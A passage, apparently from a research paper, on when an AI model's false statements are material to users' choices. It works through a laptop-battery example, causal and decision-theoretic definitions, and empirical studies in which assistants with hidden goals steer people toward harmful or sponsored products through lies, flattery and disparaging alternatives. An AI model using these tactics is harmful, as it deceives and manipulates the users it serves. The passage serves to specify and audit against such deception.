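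That suggestion leads to a workable rule for a specification. A false statement is material if it belongs to a set of false statements whose joint removal would change the user's choice, when removing only some of them would not. Both lies about the battery meet this condition, but the lie about the carton does not. The rule also covers lies that affect the choice only in combination, since removing either one changes the choice.

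### A second deceiver in waiting

A related problem arises if someone else would have deceived the user anyway. Suppose the assistant's lie persuades the user to buy the laptop, but without it they would have read a similar lie in the shop's listing and bought the laptop because of that. Researchers call this *preemption*. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if hers had not.

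Under the modified definition, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would then have survived, so her throw is a cause and Billy's is not. In the laptop case, the analyst holds fixed the fact that the user did not read the listing. Without the assistant's lie, the user would then not have bought the laptop, so the lie caused the purchase.

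*Counterfactual harm* (2022) handles a similar case by comparing outcomes along one causal path. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, which Eve would otherwise have stolen. The paper compares this outcome with one in which Alice does not steal the clubs and Eve still does nothing, as she actually did. Bob keeps his clubs in the second outcome, so Alice has harmed him.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) combine actual causation with utility. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default level of utility. People who disagree about whether an act was harmful can then be disagreeing about the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern consider this an advantage. For deception, choosing the default raises the same issue as choosing whether to compare the false impression with silence or with the truth.

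No definition of actual causation is generally accepted. Beckers argues that testing definitions against examples cannot produce a consensus by itself, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) examines successive versions of a rival definition by Andreas and Günther. Most of this work assumes that causes fully determine their effects, which is doubtful for a user's choice. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) extends the theory to models without this assumption.

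A developer need not wait for this debate to end, since every definition applied here to the two lies gives at least one of them a causal role. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies Halpern's modified definition to explicit lists of possible causes and of variables to hold fixed. An auditor could similarly list an assistant's false statements and the circumstances to hold fixed.

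### Flattery

An assistant can also change a choice without changing what the user believes about the product. Suppose the laptop buyer knows that the chance of a good battery is 30%. The assistant says nothing about the battery but praises the user's taste, and this makes buying the laptop 60 more enjoyable. Buying is now worth −40 + 60 = +20, so the user buys. (If the praise were false and led the user to overrate their own taste, it would create a false impression about that, but not about the battery.)

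The causal definitions misclassify this case. A user who could see the battery would buy the laptop if it was good and skip it if it was worn, with or without the praise. Adding the arrow therefore removes the assistant's influence and changes the user's choice in 70% of cases. Under the 2022 definition, the assistant has an incentive to deceive the user about the battery. The 2023 definition gives a similar result whenever the battery is worn. The user counts as having a false belief because they act as though the battery were good and would have skipped the laptop had they known the truth. Yet their estimate of 30% is what the evidence supports.

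Stronger flattery reverses both results. If the praise adds 150 to the user's enjoyment of buying, the user buys the laptop even when they know its battery is worn. The added arrow then no longer removes the assistant's influence, so under the 2022 definition the assistant has no incentive to signal anything about the battery. And since the user's action no longer depends on the battery, under the 2023 definition the user has no belief about it.

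The 2022 definition can also miss a lie when the assistant flatters the user. Suppose the assistant lies about the battery to sell the laptop and, in the same transaction, flatters the user into adding a bag. Even if the user could see the battery, the assistant could still influence the decision through flattery about the bag. Under the 2022 definition, the assistant therefore has no incentive to signal, and so no incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that when influence serves such a "double purpose", it is unclear how to separate the incentives without modeling beliefs explicitly.

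An auditor can avoid these errors by measuring the user's belief separately from their action, as Abdulhai and colleagues do in their work on belief misalignment. If the flattered user's belief about the battery is still 30%, the assistant has created no false impression about it, whatever the user buys. The AI Act separates manipulative techniques from deceptive ones, and a specification could do the same.

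Separating the categories does not settle every case, because two influences can each be enough to produce the same choice. Suppose the assistant sends message B, which raises the user's belief to 55%, and also gives the milder praise. Either alone would have led the user to buy the laptop. Under a rule that removes only false statements, message B would count as immaterial, because the flattered user would still buy with a belief of 30%. To show that message B is material, the auditor has to remove the flattery as well, which returns the value of buying to −40. Whether that is the right comparison depends on whether the pleasure of being praised belongs in the user's utility function.

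## What must be known about the user's values and options

To work out how much someone loses from a false impression, an analyst has to know how much that person values each outcome and what else they could do. An assistant seldom knows either in full. The laptop example allowed for some of this uncertainty by including three possible buyers, who would lose 60, 100 or 160 from a worn battery, but real losses can take any value.

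Suppose every user gains 100 from a good battery, while the loss from a worn one, *L*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. The average of these losses is 100, so the average user is the original one, whom message A does not harm. Someone who puts the chance of a good battery at *p* buys the laptop if 100*p* is greater than *L*(1 − *p*), or in other words if

*L* < 100*p* / (1 − *p*).

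At the warranted belief of 30%, this limit is about 43. Everyone would lose at least 50, so nobody buys. Message A raises the belief to 45% and the limit to about 82, so the users who would lose between 50 and 82, about 32% of all users, now buy.

At the warranted belief, buying is worth 30 − 0.7*L*, so each of these buyers has an expected loss of 0.7*L* − 30. This loss rises from 5 at an *L* of 50 to about 27 at an *L* of 82, and averages about 16. Averaged over all users, including the 68% who still skip the laptop, the loss from message A is about 5. Message B raises the limit to about 122 and changes the choice of 72% of users. They lose about 30 each, so the average loss over all users is about 22.

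There is a simpler way to write the loss. Let *t* be the belief above which a user buys, and let the stakes be the sum of what they gain from a good battery and lose from a worn one. If *t* lies between the warranted belief *w* and the false belief, the user buys by mistake and

Loss = (*t* − *w*) × stakes.

The desk worker, for example, has a threshold of 37.5% and stakes of 160, which gives 0.075 × 160 = 12. An assistant that knew only the threshold could tell whether a message changes the choice, but it would need the stakes to tell how much the user would lose from the change.

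### Beliefs that are worse for every user

Some false impressions are worse than others whatever the user wants. Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, looks for these cases. One belief is more damaging than another for a family of preferences if, in the true state, it never leads anyone with those preferences to a higher payoff and leads at least one of them to a lower payoff. There are many ways to define "further from the truth", and Sobel pairs each with a family for which the two rankings agree exactly. Three of the pairs are:

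| Notion of deception | A belief is more deceptive than another if | Family of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | the other belief lies on the straight line between it and certainty in the truth | All preferences |
| Binary-action | it makes the acceptable states less probable when the true state is acceptable, or more probable when the true state is not | Accept-or-reject choices, with a fixed gain in acceptable states and a fixed loss in the others |
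| Proportional | it lowers the odds of the true state against at least one other state and raises them against none | One right action for each state, and no payoff for any other action |

Suppose again that the battery could be good, worn or dead, and that it is worn. A fairly accurate message leads the user to assign probabilities of 20% to good, 60% to worn and 20% to dead. Another message leads them to assign 40%, 20% and 40%. Averaging this second belief equally with certainty that the battery is worn gives exactly the first belief, so the second message is strongly deceptive compared with the first. Whatever their values and options, no user can do better with the second belief than with the first.

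A third message leaves the user at 50% good, 35% worn and 15% dead. It lowers the odds of "worn" against both alternatives, so it is proportionally deceptive compared with the first message. It can only hurt a technician choosing between leaving the battery alone, reconditioning it and replacing it, where each state has one right response. But it can help a buyer who would gain 100 from either a good or a worn battery and lose 500 from a dead one. After the accurate message, buying looks worth 80 − 100 = −20, so the buyer skips a laptop that would have suited them. After the less accurate message, buying looks worth 85 − 75 = +10, so they buy it and gain 100.

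The third message is worse than the first for a buyer who will accept only a good battery, because it raises the probability of a good battery from 20% to 50%. A developer therefore needs to know which states the user would accept to rank messages for accept-or-reject choices, but not how much the user gains or loses.

The proof for strong deception is in Sobel's earlier paper. It starts with a belief that puts some weight on the truth and the rest on an error. Each action has a payoff in the true state and an expected payoff under the error, and the user picks the action with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose the weight on the truth rises and the user switches to a new action. If the new action had a lower payoff in the true state than the old one, it would need a higher expected payoff under the error for the user to pick it. But then its advantage would have been even larger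 when the error had more weight, so the user would have picked it already. Moving a belief straight toward the truth therefore never lowers any user's payoff in the true state.

For the converse, Sobel constructs a person who does better with the supposedly worse belief whenever the supposedly better one is off the line. This person chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth more than 0 in the true state, and would take the risky action only if they held the supposedly worse belief. The buyer who would accept a worn battery is an example.

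Sobel concludes that the proper definition of deception depends on what one knows about the receiver's preferences. The narrower the family of preferences the receiver might have, the more pairs of beliefs one can rank. Accept-or-reject preferences fit decisions about whether to buy something, and preferences with one right action per state fit decisions about which product to buy. For decisions about how much to buy, Sobel offers another definition, under which a seller who exaggerates is deceptive if a more moderate exaggeration was available. Strong deception is the cautious choice when one knows nothing about the receiver's preferences, but with three or more states it leaves most pairs of beliefs unranked.

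Another notion in the talk is simply making the truth less probable. It matches a family of logarithmic preferences, such as those of a gambler who divides a fixed stake among all the states and whose payoff is the logarithm of the amount on the true one. Few users of an assistant are in the gambler's position, so ranking messages only by the probability they leave on the truth can give a different order from ranking them by the harm they do.

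### Two states: the direction of harm but not its size

The first proof also works for a speaker who has evidence but is not certain. We replace the truth with the belief that evidence warrants, and the payoff in the true state with expected utility under that belief.

When there are only two states, a belief is a single probability, and message A's 45% is between the warranted 30% and message B's 55%. Message A therefore never causes any user a larger loss than message B does, and an assistant can know this without knowing anyone's utilities. But it needs the utilities to know how much larger the loss from message B is. The difference is 40 for the original user and zero for the desk worker. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, as it might be in a decision about surgery, the losses would be too.

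When two messages err in opposite directions, even which one is worse can depend on the user. Suppose one message leaves users at 15% when the warranted belief is 30%. Someone who would lose only 25 from a worn battery should buy at 30%, so this message leads them to pass up a good purchase, while message A does not. The desk worker is led to the wrong choice by message A but not by this message. The assistant therefore has to know which of the two users it is talking to before it can say which message is worse.

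### The reasonable user

A developer who does not know a user's values can substitute those of a typical person, as the law does with its reasonable person. Under the FTC's version of this standard, an advertiser is not liable for every misunderstanding. The policy statement's example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If an advertiser targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC applies the standard to a reasonable member of that group. It expects doctors to read a drug advertisement with more knowledge than the public.

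Reasonable people can also differ in what they want. The FTC counts a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. This rule is about how people interpret a claim, but the uniform range of losses shows why a similar rule might be needed for what they want. Message A changes the choice of about a third of users, but a specification that considers only the average user, who loses 100 from a worn battery, would find no effect. A rule about significant minorities would probably count the message as material. The same rule might miss the false claim that a snack contains no nuts, which affects one user in a thousand, though the FTC's separate presumption that safety claims are material would cover that case.

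The reasonable user also needs a way of interpreting messages. Sobel points out that a reasonable receiver might be credulous, taking words at their accepted meaning, or fully rational, allowing for the speaker's habits. Suppose the seller says "good" about every good battery and half of the worn ones. A credulous buyer who hears "good" becomes certain that the battery is good, while a fully rational buyer raises the probability from 60% to 75%. If a worn battery would cost the buyer 400, they should buy only if that probability is above 80%. The claim therefore changes the credulous buyer's choice but not the rational buyer's.

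### A distribution over users

Averaging over possible users, as in the calculation with losses from 50 to 150, accounts for differences between users that are lost when the developer assumes a single typical user. But the developer has to estimate the distribution. Surveys and records of past purchases can help, and so can the conversation, since a person who asks about the battery probably cares about it more than most buyers do.

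If the developer knows very little, the average takes a familiar form. Suppose everyone's stakes are 200 and every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The users with thresholds between *w* and the false belief *b* choose wrongly, and averaging their losses over the whole population gives

Average loss = 100 × (*b* − *w*)².

The squared error is 2.25 for message A and 6.25 for message B. Forecasters often use squared error to score predictions, and here it equals the average harm to a population if we know only its stakes.

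A *proper scoring rule* scores predictions so that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that every such rule with bounded scores corresponds to a decision problem with bounded payoffs, and vice versa. An auditor who chooses one of these rules to score an assistant's accuracy is therefore implicitly assuming something about what users decide and how much they have at stake.

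An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The average loss from message A is about 5 per user because a minority lose 16 each and the rest lose nothing. Adding up these losses assumes that a loss of 16 is equally bad for different people, which no record of their choices can establish.

### The worst case

A more cautious developer could ask how much harm a message would do to the user it harms most. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, do this for forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 60% of the days for which they predict a 60% chance. In their example, a forecaster predicts a 40% chance on half the days and 60% on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change what they do.

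Other people do lose from a forecast of 40% when the true chance of rain is 20%. Suppose someone values having an umbrella in the rain at 1, walking without one on a dry day at 0.5, and the other two outcomes at 0. They should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one third, so the forecast leads them to take it. At the true chance, taking it is worth 0.2 and leaving it at home is worth 0.4.

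Hu and Wu's *calibration decision loss* is the largest average loss that miscalibration could cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. It lies between the square of the average error and twice the average error, which for this forecaster is between 0.04 and 0.4. If the worst case includes users with any values, every departure from the warranted belief is material to someone.

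One can still set a minimum size for a false impression to count as material. For someone whose payoffs range from 0 to 100, rounding 30% up to 31% could lower their payoff by at most about 1.4, while Message A could lower it by about 27. But such a threshold in effect limits how inaccurate a message may be, regardless of what the actual user is deciding.

The worst case for facts is even less discriminating, because it does not distinguish a nearly settled question from an open one. Berker and colleagues, who measure the largest factor by which information could multiply a payoff, prove that the factor for perfect information is always a whole number, provided the decision-maker forgets nothing. It is 1 if the information cannot help anyone and otherwise at least 2. Suppose that, at the warranted belief, the laptop has a 30% chance of being good, and that buying a good one is worth 70, avoiding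 a worn one is worth 30 and a mistake is worth nothing. Without information, either choice is worth 21 on average. With perfect information, the user chooses correctly in either case and averages 42, so the factor is 2. Someone who was 99% sure of the battery's condition could reach the same factor if the right choice were worth 1 in the likely case and 99 in the unlikely one.

| What the assistant assumes about the loss from a worn battery | Cost of message A | Cost of message B |
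|---|---|---|
| It is 100, as for the average user | 0 | 40 |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 | about 5 | about 22 |
| It is whatever makes the message most harmful, between 50 and 150 | about 27 | about 56 |

The last row is more useful because it limits the worst case to a stated range. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) suggests a similar approach for forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of loss functions, makes the predictions reliable for that set, and advertises the set so that users can check whether it includes their own loss function. An assistant's developer could promise that the assistant's statements about batteries are accurate enough for anyone who would lose between 50 and 150. None of these people would buy if they believed the chance was below one third, so raising a 30% chance to 33% is immaterial to them. Someone who would lose 45 might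 buy by mistake, but could see that the promise does not cover them.

Restrictions also matter for auditing. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show that an auditor who sees only an assistant's predictions and their outcomes cannot, in general, estimate calibration decision loss from any finite number of records. Estimation becomes feasible if the auditor compares the predictions only with simple corrections, such as those that never reverse the order of two predictions. It is still not feasible if the auditor allows every correction that changes gradually. An auditor who can read the evidence behind each message avoids this problem by working out the warranted belief without waiting to see how many batteries fail.

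An honest and complete message does not need any of these assumptions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that calibrated predictions are trustworthy for every user who maximizes their payoff, whatever decision they face.

### Asking or inferring

The assistant could also ask what the user wants, without needing a complete utility function. Message A changes the choice only of people who would buy at 45% but not at 30%, so the assistant could find out whether it matters to a user by asking what they would do at each of those probabilities. To estimate the size of the loss, it would also need to ask about the stakes.

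Small errors in the answers can have large effects. If a user says that a worn battery would cost them 100 when it would really cost 80, the assistant will calculate that message A does them no harm. In fact they will buy the laptop, at an expected loss of 26.

People may also have reasons to answer inaccurately. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who reports preferences to an assistant that tries to maximize the person's payoffs. Honest reporting is then always best for the person, unless random noise can make them prefer the option that is worse for them. If they know in advance which way the noise will push them, their best report can be one that leads the assistant to the wrong estimate.

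Inferring users' values from past choices has a different weakness, because it requires knowing what they believed when they chose. A user who bought a laptop after message B has shown only that their loss from a worn battery would be less than about 122. If the assistant assumes that they held the warranted belief, it will infer a loss of less than 43. Someone with that small a loss would buy even after an honest message, so the next lie about a battery would look immaterial. A system that misled its users and then learned their values from their purchases could therefore wrongly judge its own lies immaterial.

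Both approaches reduce the user's privacy. The assistant has to learn about a person's allergies to know whether a false statement about nuts is material to them. For other statements, it might need to know about their debts, health or plans to leave a job. A fact can be legally material because the speaker knows of the listener's peculiarities, but this rule does not require the speaker to look for them. A materiality test that depends on each user's utilities would give a developer a reason to collect such details about everyone.

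### An option left out

So far the user could only buy the laptop or skip it. Suppose a repair shop will inspect the battery first for a fee worth 35. A user who pays for the inspection then buys only if the battery is good, so this option is worth 100*p* − 35.

| User's belief | Skip | Inspect | Buy without inspecting | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, the warranted belief | 0 | −5 | −40 | Skip |
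| 45%, after message A | 0 | +10 | −10 | Inspect |
| 55%, after message B | 0 | +20 | +10 | Inspect |

After either message, the user pays 35 for information that is worth only 30 at the warranted belief, so the expected loss is 5. Message A was harmless when the user had two options, but it now leads to a needless inspection. The loss from message B falls from 40 to 5. An analyst who leaves out an option can therefore make a false impression look more or less harmful than it is.

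When users can inspect the laptop and also differ in their losses, those who would lose less than about 64 from a worn battery buy without inspecting after message A, and everyone else inspects. All of them would have skipped the laptop after an honest message, so the share of users whose choice changes rises from 32% to 100%. The average loss rises only slightly, from about 5.1 to 5.7. For message B, the share rises from 72% to 100%, while the average loss falls from about 22 to 8. A threshold on the share of changed choices would now treat the two messages as equally serious and much worse than before, even though the average loss from message B has fallen by more than half.

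The right to return a laptop has a similar effect. If the time and postage for sending back a worn one amount to a loss of 60 for the original user, their payoffs become those of the desk worker, and each message leaves them 12 worse off in expectation. If the loss is only 20, buying is the best choice even at 30%, and neither message does any harm. The FTC accepts only part of this reasoning. It says that a money-back guarantee is no defense, because it does not make up for the often considerable time and expense of returning a large item. But it also says that an honored guarantee can affect whether it prosecutes.

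A speaker may not know how much it costs the listener to check a claim. In an example that Sobel takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász, a receiver can pay to audit a favorable report. If auditing is cheap for them, they audit, and a false report costs them the fee. If it is expensive, they act on the report and make a worse decision. The sender does not know how expensive auditing is for the receiver, so it cannot tell which of these losses a lie will cause.

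The option set also has to include decisions the user makes before the final one. The FTC has found deception in misleading "door openers", such as a seller's false account of why they are calling, even when the buyer learns the truth before paying. The lie has no effect in a model that contains only the purchase, so the model also has to include the decision to let the seller in, where the lie leads the buyer to waste an evening.

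### More options and more decisions

*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) examines when changing the decision someone faces makes information more valuable to them, whatever the information and whatever they believed beforehand. In one example, a doctor treats a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first the doctor can either do nothing or put the hand in a cast. Adding the option of surgery, which is best only if the doctor is confident that the bone is out of place, never makes information less valuable. Adding the option of gentle exercises can make it less valuable, because exercises become the best choice when the doctor is unsure, and a little more information then doesn't change that choice.

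Like the exercises, the inspection becomes the best choice for a range of beliefs, here between 35% and 65%, where the user would otherwise have either skipped or bought the laptop. At a belief of exactly 50%, a free test that is right 51% of the time was worth 1 to the user without the inspection. With the inspection available, the test is worth nothing, because the user pays for the inspection whatever the result. At the warranted belief of 30%, a free test that is right 60% of the time used to be worth nothing. It is now worth 1.9, because a "good" result leads the user to pay for an inspection. So if a repair shop opens nearby, a fact that an assistant had classed as immaterial might become material.

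Whitmeyer proves a general condition in terms of the *value function*, the best expected utility that a person can attain at each belief. Information becomes more valuable in every case exactly when the new value function minus the old one is convex, which means that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that this condition holds exactly when the new decision problem is equivalent to the old one plus a separate, parallel decision, with the two payoffs added together. This follows because any convex function of beliefs is the value function of some decision problem, apart from technical conditions, so the difference between the two value functions also represents a decision problem. The title of an earlier paper, *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*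 (2025), states the main consequence.

For false impressions, it helps to distinguish adding an option from adding a decision. Suppose the laptop buyer will also decide whether to buy a second laptop from the same batch for a relative, and a worn battery in the second laptop would cost the buyer 60. After message A, they skip the first laptop and buy the second, for a total loss of 0 + 12 = 12. After message B, they buy both and lose 40 + 12 = 52. A separate decision cannot have a negative loss relative to the honest message, so adding one never lowers the total. If a developer has listed the user's options correctly but overlooked some separate decisions, the calculated loss is a lower bound.

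This makes it hard to certify a false impression as harmless. The mushroom game that Sumers and colleagues studied shows how a lie that helps with one choice can do harm in the next. A developer cannot list every later decision that might depend on a belief about a laptop, such as whether to take it on a long trip or how to describe it when selling it. Some false beliefs are corrected before they cause much trouble, since anyone who buys the laptop will soon learn how long the battery lasts. For a similar reason, the FTC looks closely at a case before filing a complaint about cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate. But a person who decided against the laptop because of a false claim may never find out that the claim was false.

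Users also repeat what an assistant tells them. Suppose the original user tells ten friends that the chance of a good battery is 45%, and the friends' losses are spread evenly between 50 and 150. If the friends believe the claim and each considers a similar laptop, they lose about 51 in total, while the user loses nothing. A test limited to the user's own choice will miss this harm unless the analyst counts passing on the claim as one of the user's actions and includes the friends' interests in the utility function. The assistant has even less information about the friends' values than about the user's.

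Comparing losses from different decisions requires a common unit. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that two ordinary units can give conflicting comparisons, even for one person with one utility function for money. In the paper's example, one decision is whether to accept an even bet of $1,000. The other is whether to take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. In each case, the person could learn the gamble's result before choosing.

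Suppose the person is risk-averse, with utility 1 − *e*^(−*x*/3,000) for a gain of *x* dollars. Learning the result of the even bet raises their expected utility by about 0.142, and learning the result of the other gamble raises it by about 0.123. But they would pay at most about $460 to learn the first result and about $620 to learn the second. The rankings differ because the second decision leaves them richer on average, and an extra dollar adds less utility to someone who is richer. The paper proves that the two units always rank information in the same order across decisions only if utility is linear in money, meaning the person is indifferent to risk.

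For a wider class of utility functions, which includes this one, the paper recommends the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a person values as much as a gamble. The increase in this amount then equals the price the person would pay for the information. The increase is also the same whether one calculates it for a single decision or for everything the person does, provided the payoff from that decision is statistically independent of the rest. The two laptops from the same batch do not meet this condition, because one fact about the batteries affects both purchases. To measure a risk-averse buyer's loss from a false impression, an auditor would have to evaluate the two purchases together.

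## Users who do not choose optimally, and how changes in choice are measured

The calculations so far assume that users always pick the option that looks best given their beliefs. People often don't, so a false impression can change what a user does without changing which option looks best, or the other way round.

Suppose the assistant tells the laptop buyer that the designers of a famous sports car also designed this laptop. The claim is false and unrelated to the battery, and the user wouldn't enjoy owning the laptop any more if the claim were true. With a 30% chance of a good battery, not buying is still optimal. But the story makes the laptop feel special, so the user buys it.

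Suppose the assistant hides the technician's unfavorable report from a user who is determined to buy the laptop. The report lowers the chance of a good battery from 60% to 30%, so it changes the optimal action from buying to skipping. But this user would have bought the laptop even after reading the report.

A shopping experiment comes close to both cases. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book, which the readers expected to receive. The researchers marked a fifth of the products as sponsored at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better for the reader than the rest. Readers using an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top chose one 22.4% of the time. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those books, the figure was 61.2%. Warning readers in advance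 and labeling the books "Sponsored" lowered it only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. A reader who knows that a recommendation is an advertisement has good reason to discount it, but most still followed it. (A choice of book has no single right answer, so the experiment cannot show how many readers chose badly.)

### Which choice should count

An auditor can work out the optimal action from the evidence and the user's values and options, without a theory of how people make mistakes. Judging materiality by the optimal action also avoids blaming a speaker for a reaction nobody could have foreseen, and the FTC's condition that consumers act reasonably has a similar effect. This approach protects careless users too. If only actual choices counted, an assistant could pass the test while hiding a worn battery from anyone who tends to ignore technicians' reports, even though that person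 might have paid attention this time.

But people are harmed by what they actually do. The story about the sports car lowers the buyer's expected utility by 40, as message B does, yet it is not material under a test based on optimal choice because the claim is irrelevant. Sellers make irrelevant claims because those claims persuade buyers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material for much the same reason, and the evidence it accepts for other claims concerns what real consumers think and do. Actual choices are also easier to check, because an experimenter can observe them without first determining what each user values.

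Each standard misses a kind of deception that the other catches, so a specification could treat a false impression as material if it changes either choice. That would broaden the test by an amount that depends on how erratically people choose.

### A noisy choice

A common way to model imperfect choice, the *logit* model, makes an option more likely the better it looks, but never certain. For the laptop, suppose

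Probability of buying = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.02 × EU)),

where EU is the expected utility of buying under the user's own belief and exp is the exponential function. A user who thinks buying and skipping are equally good buys half the time.

| Message | User's belief | Expected utility of buying, by that belief | Probability of buying | Expected loss, compared with the honest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
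| Honest and complete | 30% | −40 | 31% | 0 |
| Message A | 45% | −10 | 45% | 5.6 |
| Message B | 55% | +10 | 55% | 9.6 |

The probabilities of buying are close to the beliefs only because of the number 0.02. The expected loss is the rise in the probability of buying times 40, the loss from buying at the warranted belief. When users chose optimally, message A caused no loss and message B caused a loss of 40. With noisy choices, message A becomes harmful because it leads some additional users to buy. Message B becomes less harmful because some users would have bought even after the honest message, and others don't buy despite the misleading one.

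Without the sharp threshold at 50%, rounding the battery's chances up from 30% to 31% now raises the probability of buying by about 0.9 percentage points. Every false impression has some effect unless it leaves buying looking exactly as good or bad as before. A specification that used this model would therefore forbid rounding unless it set a minimum size of effect.

The results depend heavily on the number 0.02, which measures how sensitive the user is to differences in value. At 0.2, almost nobody buys after the honest message, 12% buy after message A and 88% buy after message B, which is close to the old threshold. At zero, the user buys half the time whatever the message, so no false impression matters. An analyst would have to estimate this number from behavior, and it probably differs for the same person between buying a snack and buying a house.

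If users choose optimally, no false impression can leave them better off on average than the honest message, but this guarantee fails when their choices are noisy. Suppose the assistant exaggerates the problem by telling the user that the chance of a good battery is only 10%. The probability of buying falls from 31% to 17%, which improves the user's expected result by 5.7. A test based only on losses would therefore allow an assistant to exaggerate problems to such users when doing so improves their expected result.

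The same curve could also describe people who choose perfectly but whose values the analyst cannot see. The 31% who buy after the honest message might not mind a worn battery, in which case they are not making a mistake. The analyst cannot tell from purchase data alone whether these buyers made a mistake or simply had different values.

### Experiments with conversational AI

Researchers can estimate how much a false impression changes what people do by randomly assigning users to an honest or a misleading version of an assistant and comparing the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in their values and habits, including ones that nobody measured.

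Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist or one with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o, and rated them again. The first version tried to help. The second had a hidden goal and earned points for steering people toward a harmful option. The third also had a list of psychological tactics, but it was no better than the second at steering people. The study measured stated preferences, since nobody bought anything.

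In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM flagged the assistant's manipulative tactics and explained its likely motives. The main measure was how far people moved toward a false or harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Both groups talked to the manipulative assistant, so the study estimates the effect of the warnings. It doesn't estimate the effect of the manipulation, because an honest assistant might also have moved people's beliefs.

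*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing an honest and a misleading version of the same assistant. The study paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of two-option questions, so they made real choices with money at stake. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, at random.

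*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, measured beliefs and behavior separately in 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the financial part, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the decision with a model that secretly favored one fund, and divided the sum again. They then had what they believed was a chance to stake a real bonus on their strategy. The comparison group read cards that also favored one fund, so this study has no honest version either.

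Two more studies measured real actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether a conversation made people more likely to sign a real petition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a professional canvassing firm at persuading people to give to charity.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
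|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Stated preferences | Moved to a harmful purchase: 61.4% with the manipulative assistant, 28.3% with the neutral one |
| Smith and colleagues | Beliefs | Moved toward the assistant's goal: 15.3 points without warnings, 3.3 with them |
| Liu and colleagues | Real choices, paid | Correct answers: 82.4% when Claude argued for the truth, 70.2% alone, 55.1% when it argued for the falsehood |
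| Salvi and colleagues | Real choices | Picked a sponsored book: 61.2% with a persuasive chatbot, 22.4% with search |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Beliefs | Switched to the favored fund: 65% with a model told to manipulate, 35% with cards |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Choices that participants thought were real | Staked their bonus: 62% with that model, 52% with cards |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Real choices | Signed the petition: 12.8 points more after a persuasive conversation |
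| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Real choices | Gave to charity: 6.0 points more with AI than with human canvassers |

(The abstract of the study by Sabour and colleagues gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the first row, which would make the difference 27 points instead of 33.)

In the quiz, the measured effect of deception depended heavily on the comparison. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points compared with silence, when users worked alone, but by 27.3 points compared with honest answers, when Claude gave true arguments. Most other trials do not include an honest assistant that tells users everything relevant, so they do not estimate the difference that this kind of materiality test requires.

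Most of them also don't isolate false impressions. In the book study, the chatbot rarely fabricated anything. It mostly praised the sponsored books, tailored the pitch to the reader, and described the other books flatly or with caveats. Readers were most likely to pick a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot disparaged the alternatives. One-sided praise can create a false impression by omission, but it can also lead a reader to pick a book without changing what they believe about it.

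### Beliefs are a poor guide to choices

Changes in belief are easier to measure than changes in choice, but beliefs often change without a matching change in choice. In the petition study, the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, and how much people learned from the conversation was linked to changes in their attitudes but not to whether they signed. In the health part of the Google DeepMind study, 55% of people who had initially disagreed with the manipulative model switched to its favored supplement, compared with 46% with cards. The share who gave up part of a bonus to try their chosen supplement was 11.0%, compared with 9.7% with cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The DISARM warnings lowered people's trust in the assistant's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52.

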